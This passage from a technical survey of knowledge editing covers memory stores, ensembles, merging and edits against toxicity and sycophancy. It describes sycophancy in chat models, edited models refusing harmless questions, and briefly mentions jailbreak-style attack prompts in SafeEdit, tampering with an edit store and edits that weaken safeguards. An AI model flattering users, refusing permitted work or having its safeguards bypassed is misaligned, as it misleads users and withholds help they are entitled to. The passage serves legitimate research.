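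Raising the match threshold may not help. When Singh raised one from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. The gap between the best match and the second best was more informative. A score of 0.99 is weak evidence of a correct match if four unrelated edits score 0.98. In a test with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, requiring a gap of 0.15 raised locality from 57% to 100%.

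Common test sets can hide all of this. Singh tried every possible gate decision on 1,689 questions from three of them, and none required leaving the edit out to get the right answer. Every question was about an edited fact, so a gate that always opened would have done as well as a perfect one. After he deleted the matching edits for half of the questions, a perfect gate beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. Deleting edits is an artificial way to create such cases, and the figure may be quite different for real users' questions.

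### The old answer and the running costs

A store overrides the old answer without removing it. The base weights still produce "French" whenever the gate misses a question, and anyone who runs the model without the store gets the old answer every time. The method is therefore unsuitable for removing private or dangerous information from a model.

The old answer can also return partway through a reply. GRACE replaces a vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the rest of a long answer comes from the original weights. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found a related failure in a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Edits could make the model start with the right token, but its reasoning then often went back to the outdated fact.

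Adding an edit is quick, but the store adds work to each question. Ren and colleagues found that editors which store text were the quickest to update and usually slower at answering, while weight editors showed the reverse. INLAY writes an edit in 5 to 15 milliseconds. With GRACE, T5 took 1.32 times as long to answer, and this ratio stayed constant as GRACE's list grew to about 4,500 entries. WISE added about 3% to answering time with one merged copy, and about 7% with several copies after 3,000 edits. SCR has to use the base model to judge relevance before it answers, so even an unrelated question needs two model calls.

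SERAC can sometimes save time. In one test, it answered an in-scope question in 31 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the base model alone, because the counterfactual model was much smaller. An unrelated question took 92 milliseconds. SERAC's store can grow without limit, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the store.

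The store needs the same protection as the weights. Anyone who can write to it can insert a false fact within milliseconds, and without a log the change may go unnoticed.

### When to choose a store and how its gate fails

A store suits facts that change often or that someone may need to withdraw. Retrieval into the prompt is the best starting point if the model can use text in context, especially if it must also get right what follows from a fact or is available only through an API. GRACE makes sense when the same inputs recur word for word and all other outputs must stay exactly the same. SERAC must be trained on example edits, which is worthwhile if one editor will serve several models. A store is a poor choice if other people will receive the weights and run them with their own software.

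When the gate misses a question, the model usually gives the old answer fluently. This often happens only for some wordings. For example, the model gives the new answer, "English", to "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" but the old answer, "French", to "Which language did Darrieux grow up speaking?" When the gate opens wrongly, the model gives the new answer to a question the edit shouldn't affect, such as "English" in reply to a question about her birthplace. The user gets no warning in either case, and the wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one.

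To find the cause, the software should log which edit it retrieved for each question, the score, and whether the gate opened. If the right edit was in the store but the gate stayed shut, passing that edit directly to the answering component shows whether the gate caused the error or the component would have failed anyway. The test questions should include rewordings, other questions about the same subject, questions that only share words with the edit, and ordinary questions that no edit covers. The tests should be repeated as the store grows, because the software can retrieve a new entry for questions that used to go to the right edit or the base model.

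## Ensemble editing with several models or editors

Ensemble editing combines several models or editors to make one set of changes. Of the four family names, this one is the least settled. Abdali and colleagues use it for combining editing techniques, while *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) applies the word to a group of neurons inside one model. It can reasonably cover three different approaches:

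- choosing an editor for each case;
- mixing the output probabilities of an edited model and an unedited one;
- training several edited modules, and then either routing each question to one of them or merging their weights.

Routing overlaps with memory-based editing, because a router that can select no module is a gate. The version of WISE that keeps several copies of a matrix could count as either memory-based or ensemble editing.

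### Choosing an editor for each case

The simplest way to choose an editor is a fixed rule based on the number of edits and how often the facts change. A more ambitious system would predict which editor will do best on each request. No published study appears to test such a system, but existing comparisons give a rough idea of how much it could improve results.

*One for All* (2025) compared six existing editors on three models, with 1,000 edits each. On zsRE, WISE had the best average of reliability, generalisation and locality on Llama-2-7B (87%), MEMIT had the best on GPT-J (89%), and the two tied on Mistral-7B (77%). Picking the best editor for each model would average 84%, against 82% for always using WISE. On CounterFact, it would average 68%, against 66% for always using DEFER, a version of SERAC. Choosing an editor for each edit could gain more if the editors fail on different facts,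 but it would require predicting those failures or trying several editors and testing the results.

### Mixing probabilities with OnceEdit

*One for All* also proposes OnceEdit, which edits one small "plug-in" model and uses it to correct several large ones. The plug-in is TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights. OnceEdit fine-tunes all of TinyLlama's weights on the new answers, which damages much of its earlier knowledge, so OnceEdit needs a way to determine when to rely on the plug-in.

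For this purpose, OnceEdit adds a special token to the plug-in's vocabulary. The plug-in reads the question, and its score at this token, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, becomes the plug-in's weight $\alpha(x)$ for question $x$. Training pushes the weight towards 1 for edited questions and towards 0 for unrelated ones. Apart from averaging over examples, the loss is

$$
L = -\sum_{\text{edits}} \log p(y_{\text{new}} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \Big( \sum_{\text{edits}} \log \alpha(x) + \sum_{\text{unrelated}} \log\big(1-\alpha(x)\big) \Big),
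$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$ in the main tests. The first term teaches the plug-in the new answers, and the rest trains the weight.

The two models may have different vocabularies, so their lists of probabilities do not line up. OnceEdit solves this with DEEPEN, an earlier method for combining language models. It uses the tokens that both vocabularies share as anchors. For each token in a model's vocabulary, it measures how similar that token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) is to the embedding of every anchor, and converts the similarities into proportions that add up to 1. These proportions form a matrix $R$ with one row per token and one column per anchor. Multiplying a model's probabilities $p$ by its own $R$ gives a distribution over the anchors. The system can then mix the plug-in's distribution with the large model's:

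$$
\bar{p} = \alpha\, p_{\text{plug-in}} R_{\text{plug-in}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{large}} R_{\text{large}} .
$$

Suppose that, after the Darrieux edit, the plug-in gives "English" a probability of 0.9 and "French" 0.05, while the large model gives "English" 0.1 and "French" 0.8. Ignoring the alignment, and with $\alpha$ as the plug-in's weight, the mixture gives "English" $0.1 + 0.8\alpha$ and "French" $0.8 - 0.75\alpha$. "English" becomes the more likely answer once $\alpha$ passes $0.7/1.55$, or about 0.45. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, "English" has a probability of 0.42 and "French" 0.50. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.425.

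The threshold depends on the probability the large model assigns to its answer. If it assigned "French" only 0.4, a weight of 0.26 would be enough. Wrongly high weights on unrelated questions are therefore most likely to change answers to which the large model assigned a low probability.

The mixture is a distribution over anchors, but the large model has to continue the text in its own tokens. OnceEdit therefore uses gradient descent to search for a distribution over the large model's vocabulary that matches the mixture when multiplied by $R_{\text{large}}$. DEEPEN starts this search from the large model's own prediction, which favours the old answer, whereas OnceEdit starts from zeros. Before searching, OnceEdit also replaces the mixture with 1 for the leading anchor and 0 for all others, so a narrow lead of 0.50 to 0.425 becomes 1 to 0. This makes the edit firmer but discards how close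 the decision was.

### How well OnceEdit works

The table gives OnceEdit's scores after 1,000 edits, as percentages. In each pair, the first figure comes from teacher forcing and the second from free generation.

| Test set | Large model | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Llama-2-7B | 99 / 99 | 92 / 89 | 99 / 99 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | 95 / 93 | 88 / 83 | 98 / 96 |
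| zsRE | GPT-J | 84 / 84 | 76 / 76 | 99 / 99 |
| CounterFact | Llama-2-7B | 99 / 99 | 81 / 82 | 62 / 36 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | 94 / 94 | 76 / 76 | 62 / 37 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 94 / 93 | 76 / 74 | 53 / 23 |

Unusually, reliability hardly changes when the model has to write the answer itself (free generation). By comparison, on zsRE with Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's reliability fell from 78% to 3% and WISE's from 84% to 58%. GRACE reached 100% in free generation but never gave the new answer when the question was reworded.

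The learned weight provides most of the protection for other facts. In free-generation tests on Llama-2-7B with zsRE, mixing with a fixed weight gave 88% reliability but only 2% locality. The learned weight raised locality to 99% and left reliability unchanged. The changes to the search then raised reliability to 99%.

On CounterFact, the learned weight raised locality only from 11% to 40%, and the changes to the search reduced it to 36%. The gate's training may explain the difference between the test sets. Its unrelated examples came from the training portions of zsRE and CounterFact, so they resembled the test questions. Since zsRE's unrelated questions usually come from another collection, the plug-in may have learned partly to recognise their style. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are worded much like the edits, so they are a better guide to what would happen to Montesquieu. Results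 were worse still on newer models, with locality in free generation between 16% and 25% after 200 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and a later version of Mistral-7B.

The amount of shared vocabulary may matter too. TinyLlama shares 31,999 tokens with Llama-2-7B, 24,184 with Mistral-7B and 17,830 with GPT-J. Reliability on zsRE falls in the same order. With a fixed weight and DEEPEN's original search, reliability was 88%, 73% and 20% respectively. Three models are too few to rule out other causes, but the overlap is easy to check before choosing a plug-in.

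*One for All* did not test sequential edits or questions that chain several facts. Multi-fact questions could be difficult for OnceEdit because the large model never receives the new fact. If someone asks whether Darrieux's mother tongue descends from Latin, giving the small model a low weight keeps the old answer, while giving it a high weight leaves the reasoning to a model that fine-tuning has damaged.

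### Routing among adapters

An adapter is a small trainable module that runs beside a model's frozen weights. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. An editor can train several adapters on different edits and select one for each question. This does not require a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward step already consists of several alternative modules.

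Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, add several such modules, called experts, to the feed-forward step of one layer. For each token, a router selects one expert $e$ and gives it a score $g_e$. With $x$ as the token's vector and $\lambda$ now a fixed scaling factor, the layer's output becomes

$$
h = W_0 x + \lambda\, g_e W_e x ,
$$

where $W_0$ stands for the frozen original weights and $W_e$ for the expert's. The router also receives the embedding of any named entity in the question. "Danielle Darrieux" appears in both the edited question and its rewordings, so this should help send them to the same expert. It did so for about 78% of rewordings in one test, and Wang and Li suspect that wrong routing causes most of the failures on rewordings.

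MEMoE works much better when all the edits are made in one batch. With 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B in a single batch, reliability was 99.3% and generalisation 75.7%. With the same number of edits in 100 successive batches of ten, reliability was 69.5% and generalisation 42.6%. Locality stayed at 99.7% or above in both cases. The design alone does not explain the high locality, because the router selects an expert for every token, including those in unrelated questions. *One for All* omits MEMoE from its comparison because the code was unavailable.

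Wang and Li (2024) studied the losses over a sequence of edits further in *LEMoE*. Almost every edit worked immediately after training, but after 1,000 edits overall reliability was only about 60%, and it was close to zero for some of the earliest edits. Later training had changed the shared experts, and the router often sent a question to a different expert from the one trained on it. Changing only the order of the edits could move the score by more than 20 percentage points. LEMoE therefore adds a new expert for each batch, freezes the old ones and groups similar edits together.

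MELO, an earlier method from Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), also keeps batches of edits separate by giving each batch its own LoRA block. Its database groups the vectors of edited questions into clusters, each with a centre and a radius. If a new question falls inside the nearest cluster, the software loads the LoRA block for the closest edit in that cluster. Otherwise, the model uses only its original weights.

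MELO's blocks are small. For T5 with 60 million weights, a block adds $2 \times (512 + 1{,}024) = 3{,}072$ numbers to each of four matrices. At 100 edits per block, 1,000 edits need ten blocks, or about 123,000 extra numbers. On this model, MELO scored 0.98 on edited zsRE questions, 0.97 on rewordings and 0.72 on unrelated questions, compared with 0.96, 0.94 and 0.69 for GRACE. MELO made 2,464 edits a minute, against 48 for GRACE, which trains one edit at a time.

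But MELO can lose edits without changing any block. When a new edit lies close to a cluster with a different answer, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes any earlier edits that fall outside it. The centres also move as clusters grow. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that more updates to the centres sent more questions to the wrong block and lowered accuracy on both edited and unedited inputs. They also criticise *ELDER* (2024), which mixes several shared LoRA modules, because later edits can overwrite earlier ones.

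Their own method, SoLA, freezes each module and its key after training, and deleting the key undoes the edit. Luo and colleagues describe SoLA as the first reversible editing method, although deleting an entry from SERAC's or GRACE's store also undoes an edit. On zsRE, SoLA scored only 0.01 higher than MELO on both edited and unedited questions. The main results include no separate score for reworded questions, which are the obvious risk because SoLA, like GRACE, takes its key from the last token. MELO and SoLA were both tested on BERT, T5 and GPT-2 XL, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

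### Merging an edited model with its base

Merging produces one set of weights and needs no router. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, first fine-tune the feed-forward step of one layer on all the edits. They then average the result with the base model:

$$
W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha W + (1-\alpha) W_{\text{edited}} = W + (1-\alpha)(W_{\text{edited}} - W).
$$

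Here $\alpha$ is the base model's fixed share. The last bracket is a task vector, so merging adds a scaled-down version of the fine-tuning change to the base model. Fu and colleagues also keep only the largest entries of that change and set the others to zero. This can work because fine-tuning often moves the weights further than necessary. If 80% of the change is enough to rank "English" above "French", the edit still works, while some of the smaller side effects become too weak to alter an answer.

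With zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, merging reduced reliability from 99.8% to 97.0% and portability from 47.5% to 39.6%. It raised the score on CoQA, a test of questions about a text, from 63.6 to 75.2, slightly above the base model's 72.6. It also raised the score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, from 24.4% to 33.0%, still below the original 37.9%. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent scores for the fine-tuned model on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, with 79.0% in the main results but no more than 44.3% in the ablation study.

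Merging also had a mixed effect on locality, which fell from 36.7% to 26.4% on zsRE but rose on three other test sets, for example from 26.4% to 42.0% on a set of false statements. On that set, however, merging cut reliability from 99.1% to 84.0%. The merged model therefore needs to be tested even if the fine-tuned model passed the same tests.

Merging several separately edited models is harder. If two editors change a matrix $W$ by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, averaging the models gives $W + (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)/2$, so each edit gets only half its intended change. Adding the changes in full avoids that loss, but the edits then interfere with one another, as MEND's summed changes did. Direct merging also requires models with the same architecture, normally descended from the same base model.

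### Whether combining families helps

No published test appears to show that combining editors from different families beats the best single editor overall. The closest comparison comes from Ren and colleagues, who added SCR's retrieval to five editors and tested each combination on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with zsRE. These are the results after 1,000 edits, in percent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability | Average |
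|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR alone | 84.8 | 77.1 | 17.2 | 46.3 | 56.3 |
| AlphaEdit with retrieval | 85.3 | 76.2 | 13.8 | 29.5 | 51.2 |
| WISE with retrieval | 65.8 | 59.0 | 14.8 | 26.2 | 41.5 |
| MEMIT, ROME or MEND with retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retrieval helped AlphaEdit, whose reliability was 74.0% without it. But SCR alone had the best average at every number of edits tested, from ten upwards. The drop in portability suggests that weight changes make the model worse at reasoning from the retrieved text. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the model was too damaged for retrieval to help.

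Ren and colleagues applied both methods to the same facts, so their test does not rule out benefits from dividing the facts between editors. Some hybrids, such as MELO (fine-tuned modules with a store) and OnceEdit (a fine-tuned model with a gate), also beat simpler methods. However, *One for All* did not compare OnceEdit with retrieval into the prompt, which is harder to beat.

### When an ensemble is worth its cost

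OnceEdit makes the most sense when one set of edits has to serve several models. Compared with one OnceEdit edit shared by Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-J, editing the three models separately took 2.1 times as long with FT-L, 2.2 times with GRACE and 3.9 times with WISE. For a single model, FT-L and GRACE were quicker than OnceEdit. Connecting the plug-in to another large model requires new alignment matrices, which take about as much computation as generating 700 to 1,000 tokens.

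Both models have to run for every answer, and the system has to search for a new distribution at each token. Running TinyLlama alongside a model with 7 billion weights adds about 16% to the number of weights in memory. The method also needs the large model's embeddings and full output probabilities, so it will not work with an API that returns only text.

A store of sentences can also serve many models without any alignment. In *MindBridge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate memory module on the edits and then connect it to different language models, much as developers connect an image encoder.

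Routed adapters suit a single model that receives batches of edits someone may later withdraw. Merging is worth trying when fine-tuning has harmed general ability and the finished model must run without extra parts.

When OnceEdit gives a wrong answer, the plug-in's answer, its weight and the large model's answer usually show the cause. If the plug-in on its own still outputs "French", the edit itself failed. If it outputs "English" but its weight is low, the gate failed. If it outputs "English" with a high weight and the system still outputs "French", the likely cause is the alignment or the search.

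## Changing a tendency such as toxicity or sycophancy

People may also want a language model to stop producing insulting or hateful text (toxicity), or to stop giving way to the user's opinion when that opinion is wrong (sycophancy). These changes have no single right answer, unlike the Darrieux edit, where it is "English". They target tendencies that appear in replies to many unrelated prompts.

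A tendency has no single subject, so ROME and MEMIT have no name to derive a key from. It also has no single right output, because a reply can be polite in many ways. The edit scope is vague too. An edit against sycophancy should cover both flattery about a poem and agreement with a false date, but people will disagree about whether it should cover kind words to someone who has just lost a job.

Success is measured as a rate, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a civil reply one time and an insult the next. Small tests are therefore weak evidence. If a tester sees no toxic replies to 50 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate about one such test in twenty would produce no toxic replies.

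### Writing the request

The request has to consist of examples. It needs prompts with wanted and unwanted replies, other prompts held back for testing, and a boundary set, which contains similar prompts on which the model's conduct should not change. These invented examples are for an edit against sycophancy:

| Prompt | Wanted reply | Unwanted reply | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. What was it?" | French | English | Target |
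| "I wrote this poem in ten minutes. It's brilliant, isn't it?" | An honest opinion | Praise, whatever the poem is like | Target |
| "I'm sure Darrieux's mother tongue was French. Am I right?" | Yes | Any disagreement | Boundary |
| "In my novel, Darrieux grows up speaking English. What is her mother tongue in the book?" | English | French | Boundary |

Without the boundary set, a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. The prompt about the novel tests whether the model still accepts information it should accept. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) zeroed weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B whose removal should suppress sycophancy, then tested whether the models still updated their answers on information in the prompt. It concludes that sycophancy and this updating share weights. An edit against sycophancy could therefore weaken methods that retrieve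 corrections into the prompt, because they work only if the model accepts those corrections.

For toxicity, the boundary set might include a news report that quotes an insult, or a question about killing cancer cells. For a model that acts as an agent, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) edits either the agent's action in a situation or the moral judgement behind it.

A plain instruction is worth trying first, but its effect needs measuring too. When *THESIS-MoE* (2026) told three mixture-of-experts models to answer objectively, the user's opinion influenced their answers 8% to 29% more than before.

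### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed task vectors as a way to turn a set of examples into a weight edit. One fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of some behaviour to get the task vector $\tau$ (the change in the weights), then adds a multiple of it to the base weights $\theta$:

$$
\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau .
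$$

A positive scale $\lambda$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. To make a model less toxic, one therefore trains a copy to be *more* toxic and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

Suppose a model has only three weights, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and fine-tuning on toxic comments changes them to (2.4, −1.0, 0.2). The task vector is (0.4, 0, −0.3). Subtracting half of it from the base model gives (1.8, −1.0, 0.65).

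For small changes, a step in the opposite direction has roughly the opposite effect. If $s(\theta)$ measures how toxic the model is, then

$$
s(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx s(\theta) - \lambda\, \tau \cdot \nabla s(\theta).
$$

The same approximation holds for everything else that the fine-tuning changed, including skills the user wants to keep.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model without safety training. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the task vector and used a classifier to check 1,000 generated texts for toxicity. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

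| Treatment of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Subtracting a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction cut toxic texts to a sixth, a larger reduction than fine-tuning directly on civil comments achieved. The small rise in perplexity is partly due to a choice by Ilharco and colleagues, who reported results for the largest scale that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. A low toxicity score alone doesn't show that an edit worked, since the model in the last row of the table produced no toxic text only because it could no longer write coherently.

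The effect was weaker in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In tests on image classifiers, subtraction removed a skill most effectively when fine-tuning had improved it a lot. Ilharco and colleagues infer that a behaviour is harder to remove if the model already shows it strongly, because further training then gives a less clear direction. Sycophancy, which is common in chat models, could therefore be harder to remove.

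The GPT-2 result did not carry over well to a later model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a plain toxic vector from Llama-2-7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic vector shares with other task vectors. Its method estimates the shared components from seven models fine-tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only what is unique to the toxic vector. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

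A simpler way to remove shared components is to fine-tune two copies of the model on opposite behaviours and use the difference between their weights. In the small example, suppose fine-tuning on polite comments gives (2.1, −1.0, 0.2). The toxic copy minus the polite copy is (0.3, 0, 0). Fine-tuning changed the third weight by the same amount in both copies, perhaps because both learned the informal style of online comments, so that change cancels. Subtracting half the difference from the base model gives (1.85, −1.0, 0.5).

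*Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between models trained on contrasting styles to control how a model writes. *CreativityNeuro* applies a contrastive weight change to make answers more varied, and it raised scores on a test of divergent thinking by up to 14 percentile points on the human scale. Vectors for different traits can interfere when added together. *Personality Vector* (2025), which makes a task vector for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, reduces this interference by dropping random entries from each vector and enlarging the rest.

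### Sycophancy in a small part of the model

Sycophancy may depend on a surprisingly small part of a model. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights and traced it in ten of them to one feed-forward matrix. The edit uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one parts:

$$
W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .
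$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as are the $v_i$. Shrinking $\sigma_1$ to a fraction $c$ of its size changes the matrix by $-(1-c)\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, which is a rank-one update like ROME's. This edit needs no training. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $c = 0.5$, the edited matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 1)$. Every input with a component along the first direction gets a smaller output, even when the prompt has nothing to do with sycophancy.

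The more Noël shrank the dominant direction, the less often the models chose the sycophantic answer, and enlarging it made them more sycophantic. This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. However, the models had to choose between given answers, so the result may not hold for replies they write themselves. Besides increasing sycophancy, editing can also weaken a model's safeguards or plant falsehoods in it, as Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*.

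*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses gradient editing instead. It trains probes, which are simple classifiers, to find neurons linked to sycophancy in Google's Gemma, and then fine-tunes only the weights of those neurons. The loss includes a KL term that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. Fine-tuning only these neurons limits which weights can change, but a neuron that contributes to sycophancy may also affect other behaviours.

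Narrow changes can still harm general ability. *THESIS-MoE* tried to steer its models away from the experts most associated with the user's beliefs. This reduced the influence of the user's opinion by 23% to 41%, but cut scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to between 68% and 85% of their former level. Subtracting a constant vector from the model's activations also lowered general ability as it reduced sycophancy.

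### DINM and the SafeEdit test set

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a test set for edits meant to prevent harmful replies. It combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each case includes a safe reply, typically a refusal with a reason, and an unsafe one.

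An edit uses a single case. Testers then check whether the model also replies safely to four kinds of new prompt: the same question without the attack prompt, the same question with a different attack prompt, a different question with the same attack prompt, and a different question with a different attack prompt. These checks correspond to tests of generalisation in fact editing.

Wang and colleagues' own editor, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), works in three steps:

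1. It runs the model on the safe and the unsafe reply and compares the resulting vectors at every layer. The layer where they are farthest apart is the "toxic" layer.
2. It trains the second feed-forward matrix of that layer for a few steps and freezes everything else.
3. It adds a sentence to every user's prompt that tells the model to answer reasonable requests correctly.

The training loss has the same pattern as MEND's, with one term for the edit and one for locality:

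$$
L = -c \log p_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{harmless}}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{harmless}})\big).
$$

DINM is therefore a gradient editor. It raised the share of safe replies to new prompts from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral-7B. The added sentence alone raised the Llama model's average share of safe replies across the edited and new prompts from 44% to 65%. Tuning alone raised it to 82%, and the two together raised it to 89%.

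The choice of layer mattered more for Mistral-7B than for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Tuning a random layer reduced the average from 97% to 68% for Mistral and from 89% to 80% for Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that DINM partly erases toxic weights while ordinary safety training only bypasses them. Using a probe, they measured a 2.72% reduction in the toxicity of the edited weights. They found no change in the vectors that enter those weights, but this follows from the design, because DINM changes nothing earlier in the model.

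Wang and colleagues called the side effects relatively minor. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 55.2% to 53.4%. But they noticed repetitive text, and edited models sometimes refused to answer harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

### Retests of DINM

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a test of ordinary instructions to SafeEdit. They measured how similar the replies were before and after the edit, on a scale where 100 means the same meaning. The results for DINM were far worse than its scores on knowledge questions had suggested:

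| Editor | Llama-2-7B-Chat: safe replies to new prompts | Llama-2-7B-Chat: similarity on harmless instructions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: safe replies to new prompts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: similarity on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| FT-L | 74.0% | 76.0 | 90.6% | 64.7 |
| WISE | 57.8% | 75.0 | 78.1% | 61.4 |
| DINM | 86.7% | 13.6 | 99.4% | 3.9 |
| ToxEdit | 98.7% | 98.0 | 98.6% | 95.4 |

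The high safety figures for DINM partly reflect refusals and broken text, since a model that refuses everything counts as safe on every new prompt. DINM cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fluency score from 7.9 to 1.2. Some edits also failed to generalise. FT-L raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's safe replies from 8% to 82% on the edited prompts, but they stayed at about 20% on new prompts.

Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, trains a copy of one feed-forward matrix to produce safe replies and adds a gate, so it counts as memory-based editing. The gate is a linear classifier applied to the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. It sends harmful requests through the copy and all others through the original matrix. Without the gate, similarity on harmless instructions fell from 95.4 to 6.7, so the edited matrix alone was about as destructive as DINM.

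The gate depends heavily on its training examples, which came from SafeEdit's training set. When Lu and colleagues left out the examples with attack prompts, the share of safe replies to new questions with new attack prompts fell from 98.7% to 74.4%. The gate may therefore miss kinds of attack that SafeEdit does not contain.

Classifiers usually count a repetitive reply like "Car. Car. Car. Car." as safe because it contains nothing harmful, a problem that *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls pseudo-detoxification. In the paper's experiments, DINM with one common setting removed most unsafe replies from six models, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B wrote almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B avoided the problem. Gentler training caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies.

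Dong and colleagues therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures, chose new settings for each model and applied ten edits in sequence. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Three other models became repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. They tried only one order of the edits, and another might have worked better, but an editor that depends on getting the order right by luck isn't much use in practice.

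They also translated 100 test cases into eight languages. An edit in English rarely protected a model in the other languages, except with DINM on Qwen2-7B. Editing directly in the target language often worked poorly too, particularly in Bengali and Hindi. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM, and its edits transferred little between languages.

### SERAC's test of opinions

SERAC uses a second model to answer in-scope prompts, and an edit can be a description of the desired behavior. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with descriptions such as "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive". Their test set, ConvSent, has 15,989 topics, and the base model was BlenderBot, a chat model with 90 million weights. In-scope prompts were requests for an opinion on the edit's topic, worded in various ways, and prompts about any other topic were out of scope.

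A conversation has no single correct reply, so the score compares the probabilities of positive and negative replies prepared in advance. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the edited model's average log-probabilities per token for replies with the right and the wrong sentiment, and $\ell^+_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's value for the right ones, the score is

$$
\sigma(\ell^+ - \ell^-) \cdot \min\big(1, \exp(\ell^+ - \ell^+_{\text{base}})\big),
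$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first factor is 0.5 when the model has no preference. The second falls below 1 if replies on the topic become less likely than before.

SERAC scored 0.99 and left predictions on other topics unchanged. MEND scored 0.49 and changed those predictions considerably. Putting the edit in the base model's prompt scored 0.51, so BlenderBot made little use of the instruction. In one example, BlenderBot called vaccines dangerous before the edit and praised them afterwards.

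These edits are easier than an edit against toxicity in general, because each concerns a specific topic that the gate can detect. ConvSent also lacks difficult boundary prompts, such as a factual question about vaccines that calls for no opinion. The result shows that a store can change the sentiment a model expresses about one subject, but not that it can change a general tendency.

### Expert and anti-expert models

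Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, change a tendency without changing the base model. They fine-tune one small model on text with the wanted quality (the expert) and another on text with the unwanted quality (the anti-expert). At each token, the system combines the three models' probabilities:

$$
\tilde{p}(t) \propto p(t) \left( \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(t)}{p_{\text{anti}}(t)} \right)^{\alpha}.
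$$

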